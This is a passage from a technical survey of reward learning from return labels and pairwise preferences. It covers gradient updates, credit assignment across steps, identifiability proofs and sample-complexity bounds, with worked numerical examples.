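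However, a clip may end before the consequences of its actions appear. Suppose a clip ends just after the robot has lined up the prongs of the charger. The rater never sees the push that follows, so alignment earns a reward only if the rater already regards it as progress. A knowledgeable rater can supply useful intermediate rewards. In the driving game Enduro, raters favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, which helped the agent. But a rater who is wrong about what leads to success will reward the wrong steps, a problem that a return measured at the end of the episode does not have.

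### How one label changes the rewards

Gradient descent trains a model by changing each of its parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. To see how training on a single label changes the predicted rewards, we can treat each step's predicted reward as a separate parameter.

For a return label Y, the loss is (Y − S)², where S = r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂_H. Raising any one of the predicted rewards raises S by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to the reward of step t is −2(Y − S). With a small learning rate η, the update is

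change in r̂ₜ = 2η(Y − S).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on t. Every step of the trajectory receives the same push, proportional to the error in the predicted return.

For a comparison, the derivative of p with respect to S₁ is p(1 − p). The derivative of the logistic loss is therefore

−y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p = p − y.

The derivative with respect to S₂ is the opposite, y − p. The updates are

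change for each step of the first segment = η(y − p),
change for each step of the second segment = −η(y − p).

Each step of a segment again contributes the same amount to the update. If a state-action pair occurs d₁ times in the first segment and d₂ times in the second, its reward changes by η(y − p)(d₁ − d₂), so the reward of a pair that occurs equally often in both doesn't change. The same cancellation appears in the theory of Zhu and colleagues, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The accuracy of their estimates depends on the differences between the two trajectories' summed features.

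In the three-step example (A = 1, B = 0, C = 2), all predicted rewards start at zero. If AC is labelled with a return of 3, the error is 3, and A and C get equal upward pushes although C is worth twice as much. If a judge prefers AC to BC, p is 0.5, so A gets an upward push of 0.5, B gets a downward push of 0.5 and C gets none.

Under squared error, a return that is off by 100 produces a gradient on the rewards a hundred times as large as a return that is off by 1. A comparison's gradient on each reward is never larger than 1, even when its label is wrong. Christiano and colleagues found that squared error did much worse than comparisons in their robot tasks, and suspected that widely varying returns were the reason.

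Their assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time limits the damage further. If p is the probability that the plain model gives to the segment the rater chose, the assumption changes the predicted probability of that choice from p to 0.9p + 0.05, and the push becomes 0.9p(1 − p) / (0.9p + 0.05).

| Plain model's probability for the chosen segment | Push in the plain model | Push with 10% random answers |
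|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

With this correction, a rater's choice has little effect on training if the network assigned it a very low probability, because the choice is probably a mistake. The correction also slows learning when the rater is right and the network is confidently wrong.

Over many labels, the training updates cancel out on average once the predicted return matches the average return, or the predicted probability of each verdict matches how often the judge gives it. If the judge never errs, any finite gap between the two segments' summed rewards still predicts a frequency below 100%, so the logistic loss keeps widening the gap. Christiano and colleagues limit this growth with regularization that penalizes large network weights.

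The pushes can also cancel when the preferences are strong. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who prefers whichever option is better on two of three features, such as a robot's position, speed and stability. This judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If these comparisons are equally common, each option gets one push up and one push down, and the best fit gives all three the same return, as if the judge were indifferent.

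### Where the differences between steps come from

Neither kind of label singles out a step. One source of the differences between steps' learned rewards is that the same step appears with different steps in different trajectories. If AC is the only trajectory with a return label, gradient descent from zero gives A and C 1.5 each. Once AB and BC also have labels, A must also fit a low return with B, and C must fit a higher one with B. Repeated updates then lead to the true rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. With comparisons, A's reward rises when AC beats BC and falls when AB loses to BC.

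Steps that always occur together receive identical updates, so training never separates their rewards. Comparisons of whole attempts also never change the reward for closing the gripper if every recorded attempt to plug in the charger includes closing it exactly once. This doesn't affect the choice between such attempts, but it gives the agent no guidance on whether it could skip that step.

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) shows this mechanism clearly. It first uses the comparisons to estimate one return for each whole trajectory. A decision tree then divides the possible steps into about 20 regions by simple rules. The reward of a region is the average return per step of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by the time each spends there. This is the uniform credit of Gangwani and colleagues, applied to estimated returns. In the three-step example,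 setting the lowest return to zero gives returns of 0 for AB, 1 for BC and 2 for AC. If each step has its own region, A gets 0.5, B gets 0.25 and C gets 0.75, before a final rescaling. The gaps between these rewards are a quarter of their true size, as they were with measured returns.

In continuous tasks hardly any state occurs twice, so a neural network has to generalize between similar steps. Raising the reward of one step also raises the rewards of steps the network represents similarly, so a label that pushes every step in a clip equally can still change some rewards more than others. Suppose a 25-step clip shows a robot standing almost still for 24 steps and falling in the last one, and the judge prefers the other clip. Each standing step's update also lowers the reward of the other standing steps, so a single label can lower the reward for standing about 24 times as much as the reward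 for falling. Clips in which the robot stands without falling have to correct this. Similarly, if the network represents an aligned and a misaligned plug almost identically, their rewards will stay close.

Verma and Metcalf (2024) point out in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* that, with few labels, many reward functions rank all the labelled segments correctly but divide the rewards differently within them, and that training then selects one of them more or less arbitrarily. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty as a mismatch between training, which uses only the sums of rewards over segments, and the agent, which then uses the rewards for single steps.

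Taranovic and colleagues avoid the mismatch by using only the sums. Their model predicts the advantage of each step, its value relative to the alternatives in the same state, and adds these up over a segment to get A. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with every action in a segment weighted by e^(A/λ), where a smaller λ favours the best segments more strongly. This avoids relying on uncertain values for single steps, but it moves the credit problem to policy training, where a clumsy action in a good segment gets the same weight as the good actions around it. The policy can learn to avoid the clumsy action only because it also turns up in worse segments.

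### Weighting the steps unequally

Some methods change the formula so that one label can push some steps harder than others. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replace the sum of rewards with

w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + w_H r̂_H,

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. They argue that a few striking moments dominate people's judgements and that earlier events colour the impression of later ones. The reward r̂ₜ may therefore depend on everything in the segment up to step t, and the weight wₜ on the whole segment.

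Both the reward and the weight wₜ come from a transformer, a neural network that uses attention to calculate how much each item in a sequence should contribute to the output for another. For every step, the network produces a reward and two lists of numbers, a query and a key. How well one step's query matches another's key determines how much attention the first step gives to the second. The weight wₜ is the average attention that step t receives from all the steps in the segment.

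The push on r̂ₜ is now wₜ(y − p) for the first segment, so the reward of a step with weight 0.3 moves three times as far as that of a step with weight 0.1. But the weights are learned from the same verdicts as the rewards. When the network underrates the segment that the judge prefers, training also shifts weight towards steps whose rewards are already above the segment's weighted average. An accidental early difference between steps can therefore grow until comparisons of other segments counteract it.

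The agent also never receives the weights, because Kim and colleagues train it on r̂ₜ alone. If two steps both have a reward of 1 but weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first accounts for nine tenths of the predicted verdict, yet the agent gets the same reward for each. The weights affect the agent only by influencing which rewards the network learns.

The method still did well with human labels. Kim and colleagues trained agents on fixed datasets and compared their method with a standard reward network and with an LSTM that used history but did not weight the steps.

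| Tasks | Standard network | LSTM with history | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot manipulation | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The figures are success rates for the manipulation tasks and normalized scores for the rest. Access to history alone doesn't explain the gain in the mazes, since the LSTM had it too. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the transformer.

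Verma and Metcalf take the weights from a world model rather than from the verdicts. The world model is a transformer trained to predict the next state from the states and actions so far, and they use its attention to each step as a measure of that step's importance. The reward network predicts a return Ĝ for the segment, and each step's target is its importance times Ĝ. If the importances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and Ĝ is 2, the targets are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The training loss is the logistic loss plus a multiple of the squared difference between the rewards and their targets. The extra term pulls each reward towards its own target, so the network can learn different rewards for different steps even from one segment.

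This information about credit is reliable only to the extent that the steps most useful for predicting the future are the ones that decided the verdict. Importance also has no sign, so a mistake can get a large positive target. If the robot drops the charger and recovers, the drop may be very important for predicting what follows, and it then gets such a target if the segment's predicted return is positive. The sign of the targets depends on the level of the rewards, which is arbitrary. Subtracting 1 from each of the three rewards doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length, but it changes Ĝ from 2 to −1 and the targets to −0.6, −0.3 and −0.1, so the most important step has the lowest target instead of the highest.

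In simulated tasks, Verma and Metcalf's method recovered 15 to 20% more reward on average than earlier methods. The target was a hand-coded reward, so the gain doesn't show that a world model's attention matches what people notice. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead derives its weights from expert behaviour, so they depend on how well that behaviour covers the steps being weighted. It puts these weights directly into the Bradley–Terry formula.

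### Learning from rewards and comparisons together

Return labels and comparisons can each supply information the other lacks. In the three-step example, exact preference probabilities give A, B and C rewards of 0, −1 and 1, up to an unknown constant added to all three. These rewards predict a return of 1 for AC. If a single label gives AC's return as 3, the prediction is 2 too low over two steps, so adding 1 to every reward gives the true values of 1, 0 and 2. If the label were 0.6 too high, all three rewards would be 0.3 too high, but the differences between them would still be correct. This assumes that the judge's temperature is known. Otherwise, the learner also needs a second, different return to set the scale.

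Cao and colleagues add a learned offset to a prior reward that exists before training, such as the negative distance from a robot's gripper to an object. A network learns the offset for each step from comparisons. A comparison still pushes the offsets equally across a segment, but the prior reward already distinguishes between the steps. The offset lies between −1 and 1, and the prior reward has a standard deviation of about 1. The offsets can change the difference in reward between two steps by at most 2, so no number of comparisons can fully correct a larger error in that difference.

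*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Dual-Feedback Actor, which converts rewards into comparisons. It learns Q-values from the numerical rewards. For each state in a sample of stored steps, it compares the action the agent chose there with the action from the most similar other state in memory, and labels the one with the higher Q-value as preferred. Comparisons from people have the same form, so one loss can work for both.

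That loss trains the policy directly, without a reward model. If π(a) is the policy's probability of choosing action a in the given state, the model's probability that a judge prefers a to b is

π(a)^α / (π(a)^α + π(b)^α),

where α is a positive constant. With α = 1 and action probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the model gives the first action a 40% chance of being the preferred one. If it is the preferred one, training raises its probability relative to the other. For two whole trajectories, the formula uses the product of the action probabilities in each. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so α log π(a) takes the place of the step reward, and every action in the preferred trajectory again gets the same push.

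Khorasani and colleagues prove that the loss has a single best policy, with action probabilities proportional to e^(βQ/α), where β measures how consistently the judge prefers actions with higher Q-values. The proof requires a separate probability for every action, pairs of actions drawn uniformly, and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model on the optimal Q-values. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied, has the same optimum for a suitable setting.

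The comparisons made from rewards do not meet the last condition. If two actions have Q-values of 0.7 and 0.4 and β is 1, a Bradley–Terry judge would prefer the better action 57% of the time, but the algorithm always labels it the winner. A gap of 0.3 produces the same label as a gap of 30, so the labels lose the size of the gap, which numerical rewards include and single comparisons don't. Errors in the Q-values can also reverse a label, and Khorasani and colleagues list noise from early estimates among the method's limitations.

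Their main experiments tested the two kinds of feedback separately. In six simulated control tasks, all comparisons came from rewards, and the method matched or beat Soft Actor-Critic in most of the tasks. In a small grid world, it learned only from simulated judges and did better than methods that fit a reward model first. Each verdict was the majority vote of 500 judges. For a difference in return of 0.2, one judge is right 55% of the time, but the majority is right about 99% of the time, so the verdicts contained very little noise. These results support using one loss for either kind of feedback, but they don't show that an agent learns more from both together.

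## Proofs about what each label can reveal

Some facts about the rewards would stay hidden even if the learner had unlimited labels and so knew every average return and every preference probability exactly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse this case mathematically in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They group together all reward functions that would produce the same data, since no learner could tell them apart from that data. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group has the same best policies.

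### What exact returns leave open

Each row of the matrix D holds one trajectory's visit counts, and the vector r holds the unknown rewards. The average return labels are then Dr. If a vector v satisfies Dv = 0, adding v to the rewards leaves these averages unchanged, so r and r + v fit the data equally well. Returns therefore determine the rewards only up to the null space of D, which is the set of all such v.

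For the three-step example, the matrix is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AC | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BC | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only v = (0, 0, 0) adds nothing to all three returns, so the learner could recover 1, 0 and 2. If only AB and AC have labels, v = (1, −1, −1) is also in the null space, so the rewards 1 + t, −t and 2 − t fit both labels for any number t. The predicted return of BC is then 2 − 2t, which could be anything. In general, the labels determine the return of a new trajectory only if its row is a weighted sum of labelled rows. If that holds for every trajectory the agent can produce, the null space has no effect on which policy is best.

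The null space can be large even when every possible trajectory has a label. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) represents a trajectory as a vector with a separate entry for each combination of step number, state and action. In the example, B then has one reward as a first step and a separate reward as a second step. Adding 1 to every first-step reward and subtracting 1 from every second-step reward leaves all three returns unchanged.

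Skalse and colleagues prove exactly what remains open when the learner knows the return of every trajectory the agent can produce from the start. They allow the reward to depend on the next state too, and they discount later rewards. Without discounting, the permitted change works as follows. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Along a trajectory, the potentials in between cancel and only the last minus the first is left. If both are zero, the return stays the same. The rewards of steps that the agent can never reach are also open, as no label depends on them.

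Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for plugging in the charger and 0 for everything else. If the state with aligned prongs has a potential of 0.3 and all other states have zero, the robot instead earns 0.3 for aligning the prongs and 0.7 for the successful push. It loses 0.3 if the prongs slip out of line or the attempt ends with them aligned. Every complete attempt has the same return under both reward schemes, so return labels can't be used to determine whether alignment itself deserves a reward. The agent can still choose the best policy without this information.

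### The level that comparisons leave out

Bradley–Terry comparisons reveal only differences between returns, so the relevant matrix contains differences between rows of D:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC minus BC | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| BC minus AB | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| AC minus AB | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Each row sums to zero, so (1, 1, 1) is in the null space. Lowering every reward by 3, from 1, 0 and 2 to −2, −3 and −1, therefore changes no preference.

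More generally, comparisons cannot reveal a change in the rewards that adds the same amount to every return. Returns reveal such a change unless the amount is zero. The space of changes that comparisons cannot reveal therefore contains every change that returns cannot reveal, and has at most one extra dimension. It always has that extra dimension when all trajectories have the same length.

This count assumes that a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories. If raters compare only attempts at the same task, or only trajectories from the same initial state, as in the model of Zhu and colleagues, each group can have its own unknown constant. These constants matter if the agent can choose its group, for example by picking an easy task over a hard one, but not if chance or a person picks the group.

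Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show the same loss of information in the training objective. They prove that a wrong reward model raises the expected logistic loss by at least a constant times the variance of its errors across trajectories. If the model underrates every two-step trajectory by 6, as in the example, the errors have zero variance and the loss doesn't rise. They point out that such a shift does not affect the choice of policy in their setting, where every episode has the same number of steps.

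If a rater adds the same unknown amount to every return label, the labels don't reveal the absolute level of the returns either. The learner can then rely only on differences between scores, which reveal the same thing as Bradley–Terry comparisons. The advantage of return labels here therefore depends on knowing what a score of zero means.

### Why the level matters when an agent can stop

Now let the agent end the episode whenever it likes, with no further reward. The comparisons still come from complete two-step episodes.

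| Episode | Return with rewards 1, 0, 2 | Return with rewards −2, −3, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 |
| A, then stop | 1 | −2 |
| AB | 1 | −5 |
| BC | 2 | −4 |
| AC | 3 | −3 |

The two sets of rewards agree on every comparison between AB, BC and AC, but AC is best under the true rewards, while stopping at once is best under the shifted ones. Subtracting a constant c from each reward lowers the return of AC to 3 − 2c, so stopping becomes best once c exceeds 1.5. Setting the average reward to zero means c = 1 here. AC then remains best, but the return of BC falls from 2 to 0, the same as doing nothing. Adding a constant instead makes the agent prolong its episodes, which is wrong if the robot should finish quickly.

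Comparing episodes of different lengths can resolve this ambiguity. An episode that stops after A differs from AC only by the step C. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers AC with probability 0.88, so the reward for C must be 2; the shifted reward of −1 would give a probability of 0.27. In this example, one such exact probability is enough to determine the reward level. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the judge compares segments of every length, including single steps and empty segments, the probabilities determine the reward of every possible transition.

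Their treatment of whole episodes shows what makes a shift in rewards harmless. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of 30 in every state changes each reward by 0.9 × 30 − 30 = −3. They require the potential to be zero once the episode has ended, so the reward for the step that ends it changes by −30 instead. This equals the total discounted loss from subtracting 3 at that step and every later one, so the agent gains nothing by ending the episode.

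The repair works only if the judge adds up rewards. A person comparing a short clip with a long one may judge average quality instead, and then a constant added to every reward cancels again. Another option is to make the lengths equal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) represents an emergency stop as a run that stays in its last state until it is as long as it would have been without the stop. If the learner gives waiting its own reward, any shift applies to that reward too, so the choice between waiting and acting stays correct. The agent would choose wrongly only if it used the shifted rewards for acting and a fixed zero for waiting.

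### Why perfect judges reveal less about scale

Bradley–Terry comparisons do not determine the scale of the rewards unless the judge's temperature is known, but changing the scale alone never changes which policy is best. The relative sizes of the gaps between trajectories' returns matter more, and the learner infers these from how often the judge errs.

A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the trajectories. In the example, the learner can infer from the order AC, BC, AB that A is worth more than B and less than C. Rewards of 0.2, 0 and 2 for A, B and C fit that order as well as 1, 0 and 2 do. This makes no difference if the agent can simply choose AC. But suppose that after A the agent aims for C and ends up in B 40% of the time, while after B it always reaches C.

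| Rewards for A, B, C | Expected return, starting with A | Expected return, starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 | 2 |
| 0.2, 0, 2 | 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.4 | 2 |

The best first step is A in one case and B in the other, and no number of error-free comparisons between these trajectories can show which case holds. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons are in general insufficient when the environment involves chance.

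Comparing a wider range of segments sometimes helps. If a judge can compare several repetitions of A with several of C, the verdicts show whether three A's are worth more than one C, or five A's more than two C's, which narrows down the ratio of their rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that in some environments the order of all segments determines the rewards except for their scale. In others, the step rewards can be changed in any way that keeps their order and leaves zero at zero, and they will fit equally well.

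Judges can also compare gambles. A judge who is indifferent between BC for certain and an even chance of AC or AB values BC halfway between the other two, and we can learn this even if the judge never makes errors. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between all such gambles determine the rewards except for their unit, a constant added to every return, and changes that exact returns cannot detect either.

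| Unlimited labels | Left open for steps the agent can reach | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns | Shifts between steps that change no return | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories, known temperature | The same, plus a constant added to every return | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of segments of any length, known temperature | Nothing | Yes |
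| Preferences between gambles on whole trajectories | Shifts between steps, a constant and the unit | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the same as for gambles, and often the relative gaps | Not always, if transitions involve chance |

The results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the form of the noise. Suppose the true rewards are 0.2, 0 and 2, but the judge errs on 10% of comparisons regardless of the size of the gap, so the error rates contain no information about the gaps. With equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs, the best Bradley–Terry fit places BC exactly halfway between AB and AC, because the error rate is the same for both of the smaller gaps. The agent then starts with A and gets 1.4 on average, whereas starting with B would have earned 2.

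Return labels need no such assumption, as long as the noise averages zero. If AB, BC and AC have average labels of 1, 2 and 3, the gaps between their returns are equal whatever the shape of the noise. However, the label must rise in proportion to the return. If a person uses the upper part of a rating scale differently from the lower part, the ratings may be reliable only for ranking the returns.

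Larian and colleagues measured how tightly error-free feedback constrains the rewards. Each comparison rules out every set of rewards that would reverse it. With five pieces of feedback of each type, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards, because a demonstration implies that the chosen action beats all the alternatives at every step. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest range, because they can cover any pair of trajectories. Some ambiguity remained when all the feedback came from a single environment. Larian and colleagues did not test return labels, but an exact return gives an equation, which constrains the rewards more than the inequality given by a comparison.

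### When the outcome is not a sum

So far, a trajectory's value has been the sum of its step rewards. Ren and Xie also study outcomes that combine the step rewards by another known formula. In their all-success objective, each step reward is 0 or 1 and the outcome is their product, so a single failed step makes the outcome 0.

Their hardest case resembles a combination lock. There are H steps with two possible actions each, and an unknown code specifies the correct action at every step. The state shows only the step number. The learner is offline, meaning that it has a fixed set of trajectories and cannot try any of its own. Those trajectories contain random actions, so each has a chance of 1 in 2^H of being entirely correct. Ren and Xie prove that with n labelled trajectories, any learner's expected shortfall from the best policy is, for some code, at least

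¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H)).

The best policy always succeeds. For H = 20, even 262,144 trajectories leave a shortfall of at least 1/8.

The proof compares two possible codes that give different labels to only two of the 2^H trajectories. Unless one of those two is in the data, both codes produce identical datasets, so the learner cannot identify the correct code. If its policy favours the wrong action at even one step, it succeeds at most half the time.

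If every step were marked, a single trajectory would reveal the whole code. If the label were the number of correct steps, 21 trajectories would be enough for H = 20, provided they were a starting trajectory and 20 copies that each changed only the action at one step, with a different step for each copy. The labels are exact and each correct action appears in about half of the trajectories, so neither noise nor missing actions explain the difficulty.

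This worst-case result depends on the actions being random. If a skilled operator gets each of the 20 steps right 95% of the time, independently, about 36% of attempts succeed, and any one success reveals the complete code. Recording in the state whether a mistake has already happened would also make the problem easy, but that requires a way to detect mistakes.

### How much of the step rewards survives

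Unlimited data would eventually reveal the code, so a null space cannot describe this difficulty. Ren and Xie therefore define a reward-process coefficient, κ. For two candidate reward functions r and r′, take the ratio

(sum over steps of the average squared difference in reward) / (average squared difference in outcome),

where the averages are over the trajectories in the data. κ is the largest such ratio for any pair of candidates. A large value means that quite different step rewards can produce almost the same outcomes.

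For two codes that differ at k steps, the numerator of the ratio is k. Under the all-success rule, the outcomes differ on only two trajectories, so the denominator is 2/2^H and the ratio is k × 2^(H−1). With 20 steps, the ratio is about 10.5 million if the codes differ at every step. If the label instead counts the correct steps, the denominator is also k and the ratio is 1. Ren and Xie prove an upper bound proportional to κ/n on the squared error of the fitted step rewards. They also show that, with noisy labels, the number of labeled trajectories needed to tell two reward functions apart can grow in proportion to their ratio.

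If two different reward functions always produce the same outcomes, κ is infinite. This can happen harmlessly even when the outcome is an ordinary sum of step rewards, for instance if every reward at one step rises by 0.1 and every reward at another falls by 0.1. κ measures whether the step rewards can be recovered, which is more than the agent needs. Ren and Xie's guarantee for sums avoids this problem and matches their general formula with κ = 1.

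Their other examples lose information in different ways. In one, the outcome is the highest reward in the trajectory, much as RoboArena's progress score records the furthest point reached. If the last step always earns 1 and the others always earn less, every outcome is 1 and the labels contain no information about the earlier steps. In another, the label is the total reward in a game that ends at the first reward of zero or less. A run that fails after rewards of 1, 1 and −1 then gets the same label as a run that makes steady progress with ten rewards of 0.1.

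Recovering the step rewards may not be enough for efficient planning, so Ren and Xie use a second coefficient for planning. The all-success rule multiplies the value of a correct action by the chance of completing all the remaining steps. With ten steps left and a 50% chance of completing each, this reduces the value to about a thousandth of what it was.

Some success marks are more informative than this. Chatterji and colleagues assume that the probability of success is an S-shaped function of a sum over the trajectory, and give an algorithm whose total shortfall over N episodes grows roughly with √N and only polynomially with the numbers of steps, states and actions. Each good step raises the log-odds of success by the same amount whatever else went wrong, so even poor trajectories contain some information. Their bound also includes a factor that grows as the S-curve flattens near 0 and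 1. To imitate the all-success rule, the curve would have to be so flat for trajectories with many mistakes that this factor would grow exponentially with H, so the two results are compatible. For the charger, it matters whether attempts with one clumsy movement still sometimes succeed.

Ren and Xie prove the exponential limit for outcome labels, but the argument extends to comparisons if the judge considers only the outcomes. Two failed attempts are then equally good, so the judge must declare a tie or pick one at random. Anyone who knew both outcomes could do the same, so n comparisons give the learner no more information than 2n outcome labels. A judge who watches the attempts and prefers the one with more correct steps provides much better information, because the number of correct steps is a sum over the steps. A numerical score for the number of correct steps would also avoid the exponential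 limit.

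## Proofs about trajectory length and the number of labels needed

With a limited number of labels, an agent's reward estimates contain errors, and those errors add up over more steps in a longer episode. Theorists measure the effect in two ways. If the agent collects its own trajectories, they study its regret, which is the best policy's average return minus that of the agent's current policy, summed over K episodes. Regret proportional to √K means the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. If the agent only has a fixed set of trajectories, they ask how many it needs to find a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Such results usually leave out constant factors and logarithms, so they show how regret or the number of trajectories needed grows with the horizon H, but not how many labels a particular task requires.

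### Return labels from the agent's own episodes

After each episode, the learner of Efroni and colleagues repeats its regression of returns on visit counts. It also calculates a margin of error for the return of every policy, which is wide for policies whose visit counts differ from those in the data. It then runs the policy with the highest sum of estimated return and margin. That policy either performs well or produces a label about something the learner did not know. If the agent knows the transition probabilities of an environment with S states and A actions, its regret is at most about

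S × A × H × √K.

Finding this policy is computationally hard, so Efroni and colleagues also analyse Thompson sampling, which adds random noise to the reward estimates, with more noise where there is less data, and treats the result as the true reward when planning. This method is easy to compute but raises the bound by a factor of √(SA). If the agent must also learn the transitions, the bound becomes S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K. An agent could also skip the reward estimates and adjust its policy directly from the returns, but Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of episodes this takes can grow exponentially with H when good trajectories are hard to find by chance.

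For known transitions, Du and colleagues lower the bound by a factor of √H, to SA√(HK). Their learner begins with a planned series of policies whose visit counts vary enough to constrain every combination of rewards. Suppose SA = 20, H = 20 and all the omitted factors equal 1. To reduce the average loss per episode to 1, the learner needs 160,000 episodes under the older bound and 8,000 under the newer one. However, the planned series adds a fixed term to the newer bound. This term grows as H⁵ and is larger when some rewards are hard to isolate, so the newer bound is lower only over many episodes. The method also takes too much computation for all but small problems.

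Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) list several later results in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*. Zhang and colleagues (2025) nearly achieved the lowest possible regret with return labels in problems with a finite table of states and actions. Cassel and colleagues (2024) kept regret growth at √K in problems with very many states, provided that rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of features. Zhuo and colleagues (2026) showed that if an agent sees the total reward but not the states and actions that produced it, its worst-case regret must grow exponentially with H. The visit counts are therefore as important as the label, because the agent needs both to relate the return to the per-step rewards.

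### Return labels in a fixed dataset

Ren and Xie study a learner that cannot run trajectories of its own. Its success depends on how well the data cover the behaviour of the best policy. They measure this coverage with a coefficient C, which is the largest value, over all steps and state-action pairs, of the probability that the best policy visits the pair at that step divided by the corresponding probability in the data. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1. Each label lies between 0 and H, and its expected value is the true return.

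Their algorithm, OPAC, is pessimistic where an exploring agent is optimistic. For its current policy, it looks among the reward and value estimates that fit the data well and picks one that makes the policy look bad. It then shifts the policy towards actions that still look good under that estimate, and repeats. A policy can't win merely because the data contain little about it. Ren and Xie prove that about

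H⁴ × C / ε²

trajectories are enough, provided that the learner's candidate functions include the true reward and can represent the necessary value functions.

It is remarkable that C refers to single steps. In the combination-lock data with 20 random actions per trajectory, C is only 2, because every correct action appears in half of the trajectories. An all-success label was nearly useless there, but a sum is good enough, because of an inequality that holds for any error in the fitted step rewards:

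(average error in the return of the new policy)² ≤ H × C × (average squared error in the returns of the data).

If the fitted returns are typically off by 0.1 in the data, then with H = 20 and C = 2 the error in the new policy's average return is at most √40 × 0.1, or about 0.63. The learner can therefore estimate the return of a combination of actions that does not appear in the data.

Ren and Xie also prove that some problems require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. Their hard case is a chain with one state per step and two actions. At each step, one action has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is small. Both actions lead to the next state, so the agent has no transitions to learn. The data contain both actions equally often, so there are no gaps in coverage. The agent only has to find the better action at each step from labels for whole trajectories.

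The power of H comes from two sources. If the learner may lose ε over the whole episode, it can afford an error of only about ε/H at each step. The noise in the label matters too. When actions are random and n is much larger than H, regression estimates the reward gap between the two actions with a standard error of 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the label's noise. Setting this equal to ε/H gives

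n = 4 × H² × σ² / ε².

The next table works this out for H = 100 and ε = 5, which means a standard error of 0.05 at each step.

| Label on the chain | Noise σ | Trajectories | Growth with H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no reward for every step | 0.5 | 400 | H² |
| The total of those 100 rewards | 5 | 40,000 | H³ |
| A single mark of 0 or 100 | 50 | 4,000,000 | H⁴ |

The last row is Ren and Xie's hard case. Their label is H with probability equal to the return divided by H, and 0 otherwise. It has the right average but is far noisier than a total of independent rewards. On the same chain, moving from step labels to one total multiplies the number of labels needed by H, and replacing the total with this label multiplies it by H again. The H⁴ lower bound therefore applies to a learner that must handle any label between 0 and H with the right average, but not under the milder noise that Efroni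 and colleagues assume.

Ren and Xie compare their result with a lower bound of H³/ε² for data with a reward at every step, which they take from Xie and colleagues (2021). They attribute the extra factor of H entirely to combining many rewards into one label. The deterministic chain partly supports this, since nothing else about the problem is difficult. But with step labels the chain needs only about H²/ε², so the H³ bound must come from harder problems, and the difference between the two exponents does not measure the effect of aggregation in a single environment.

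Their upper and lower bounds also match less closely than they appear to, because the upper bound leaves out the logarithm of the number of reward functions the learner has to consider. On the chain there are 2^H of these, one for each combination of better actions, so the logarithm is about 0.7H. For this family, the two bounds may therefore differ by a factor that grows with H.

### When one label per trajectory becomes exponentially worse

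Labels for every step are often called process supervision, and a single label for the result is called outcome supervision. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, report that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) found outcome labels sufficient for offline learning under certain conditions. Ren and Xie's polynomial bound is consistent with that finding. Chen and colleagues ask whether outcome labels are also sufficient when an agent has to collect its own data, and find that it depends on the environment.

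They first give an algorithm that needs about

C_cov × d × H³ / ε²

episodes, where d is roughly the number of parameters in the reward and value models. The coverability C_cov is the coverage coefficient of the best dataset anyone could design in advance for all the policies the agent might run. The exponent 3 is no improvement on Ren and Xie's 4, because Chen and colleagues scale rewards so that a whole trajectory returns at most 1. On a scale where returns reach H, an error of ε corresponds to ε/H on theirs, and the bound becomes H⁵/ε².

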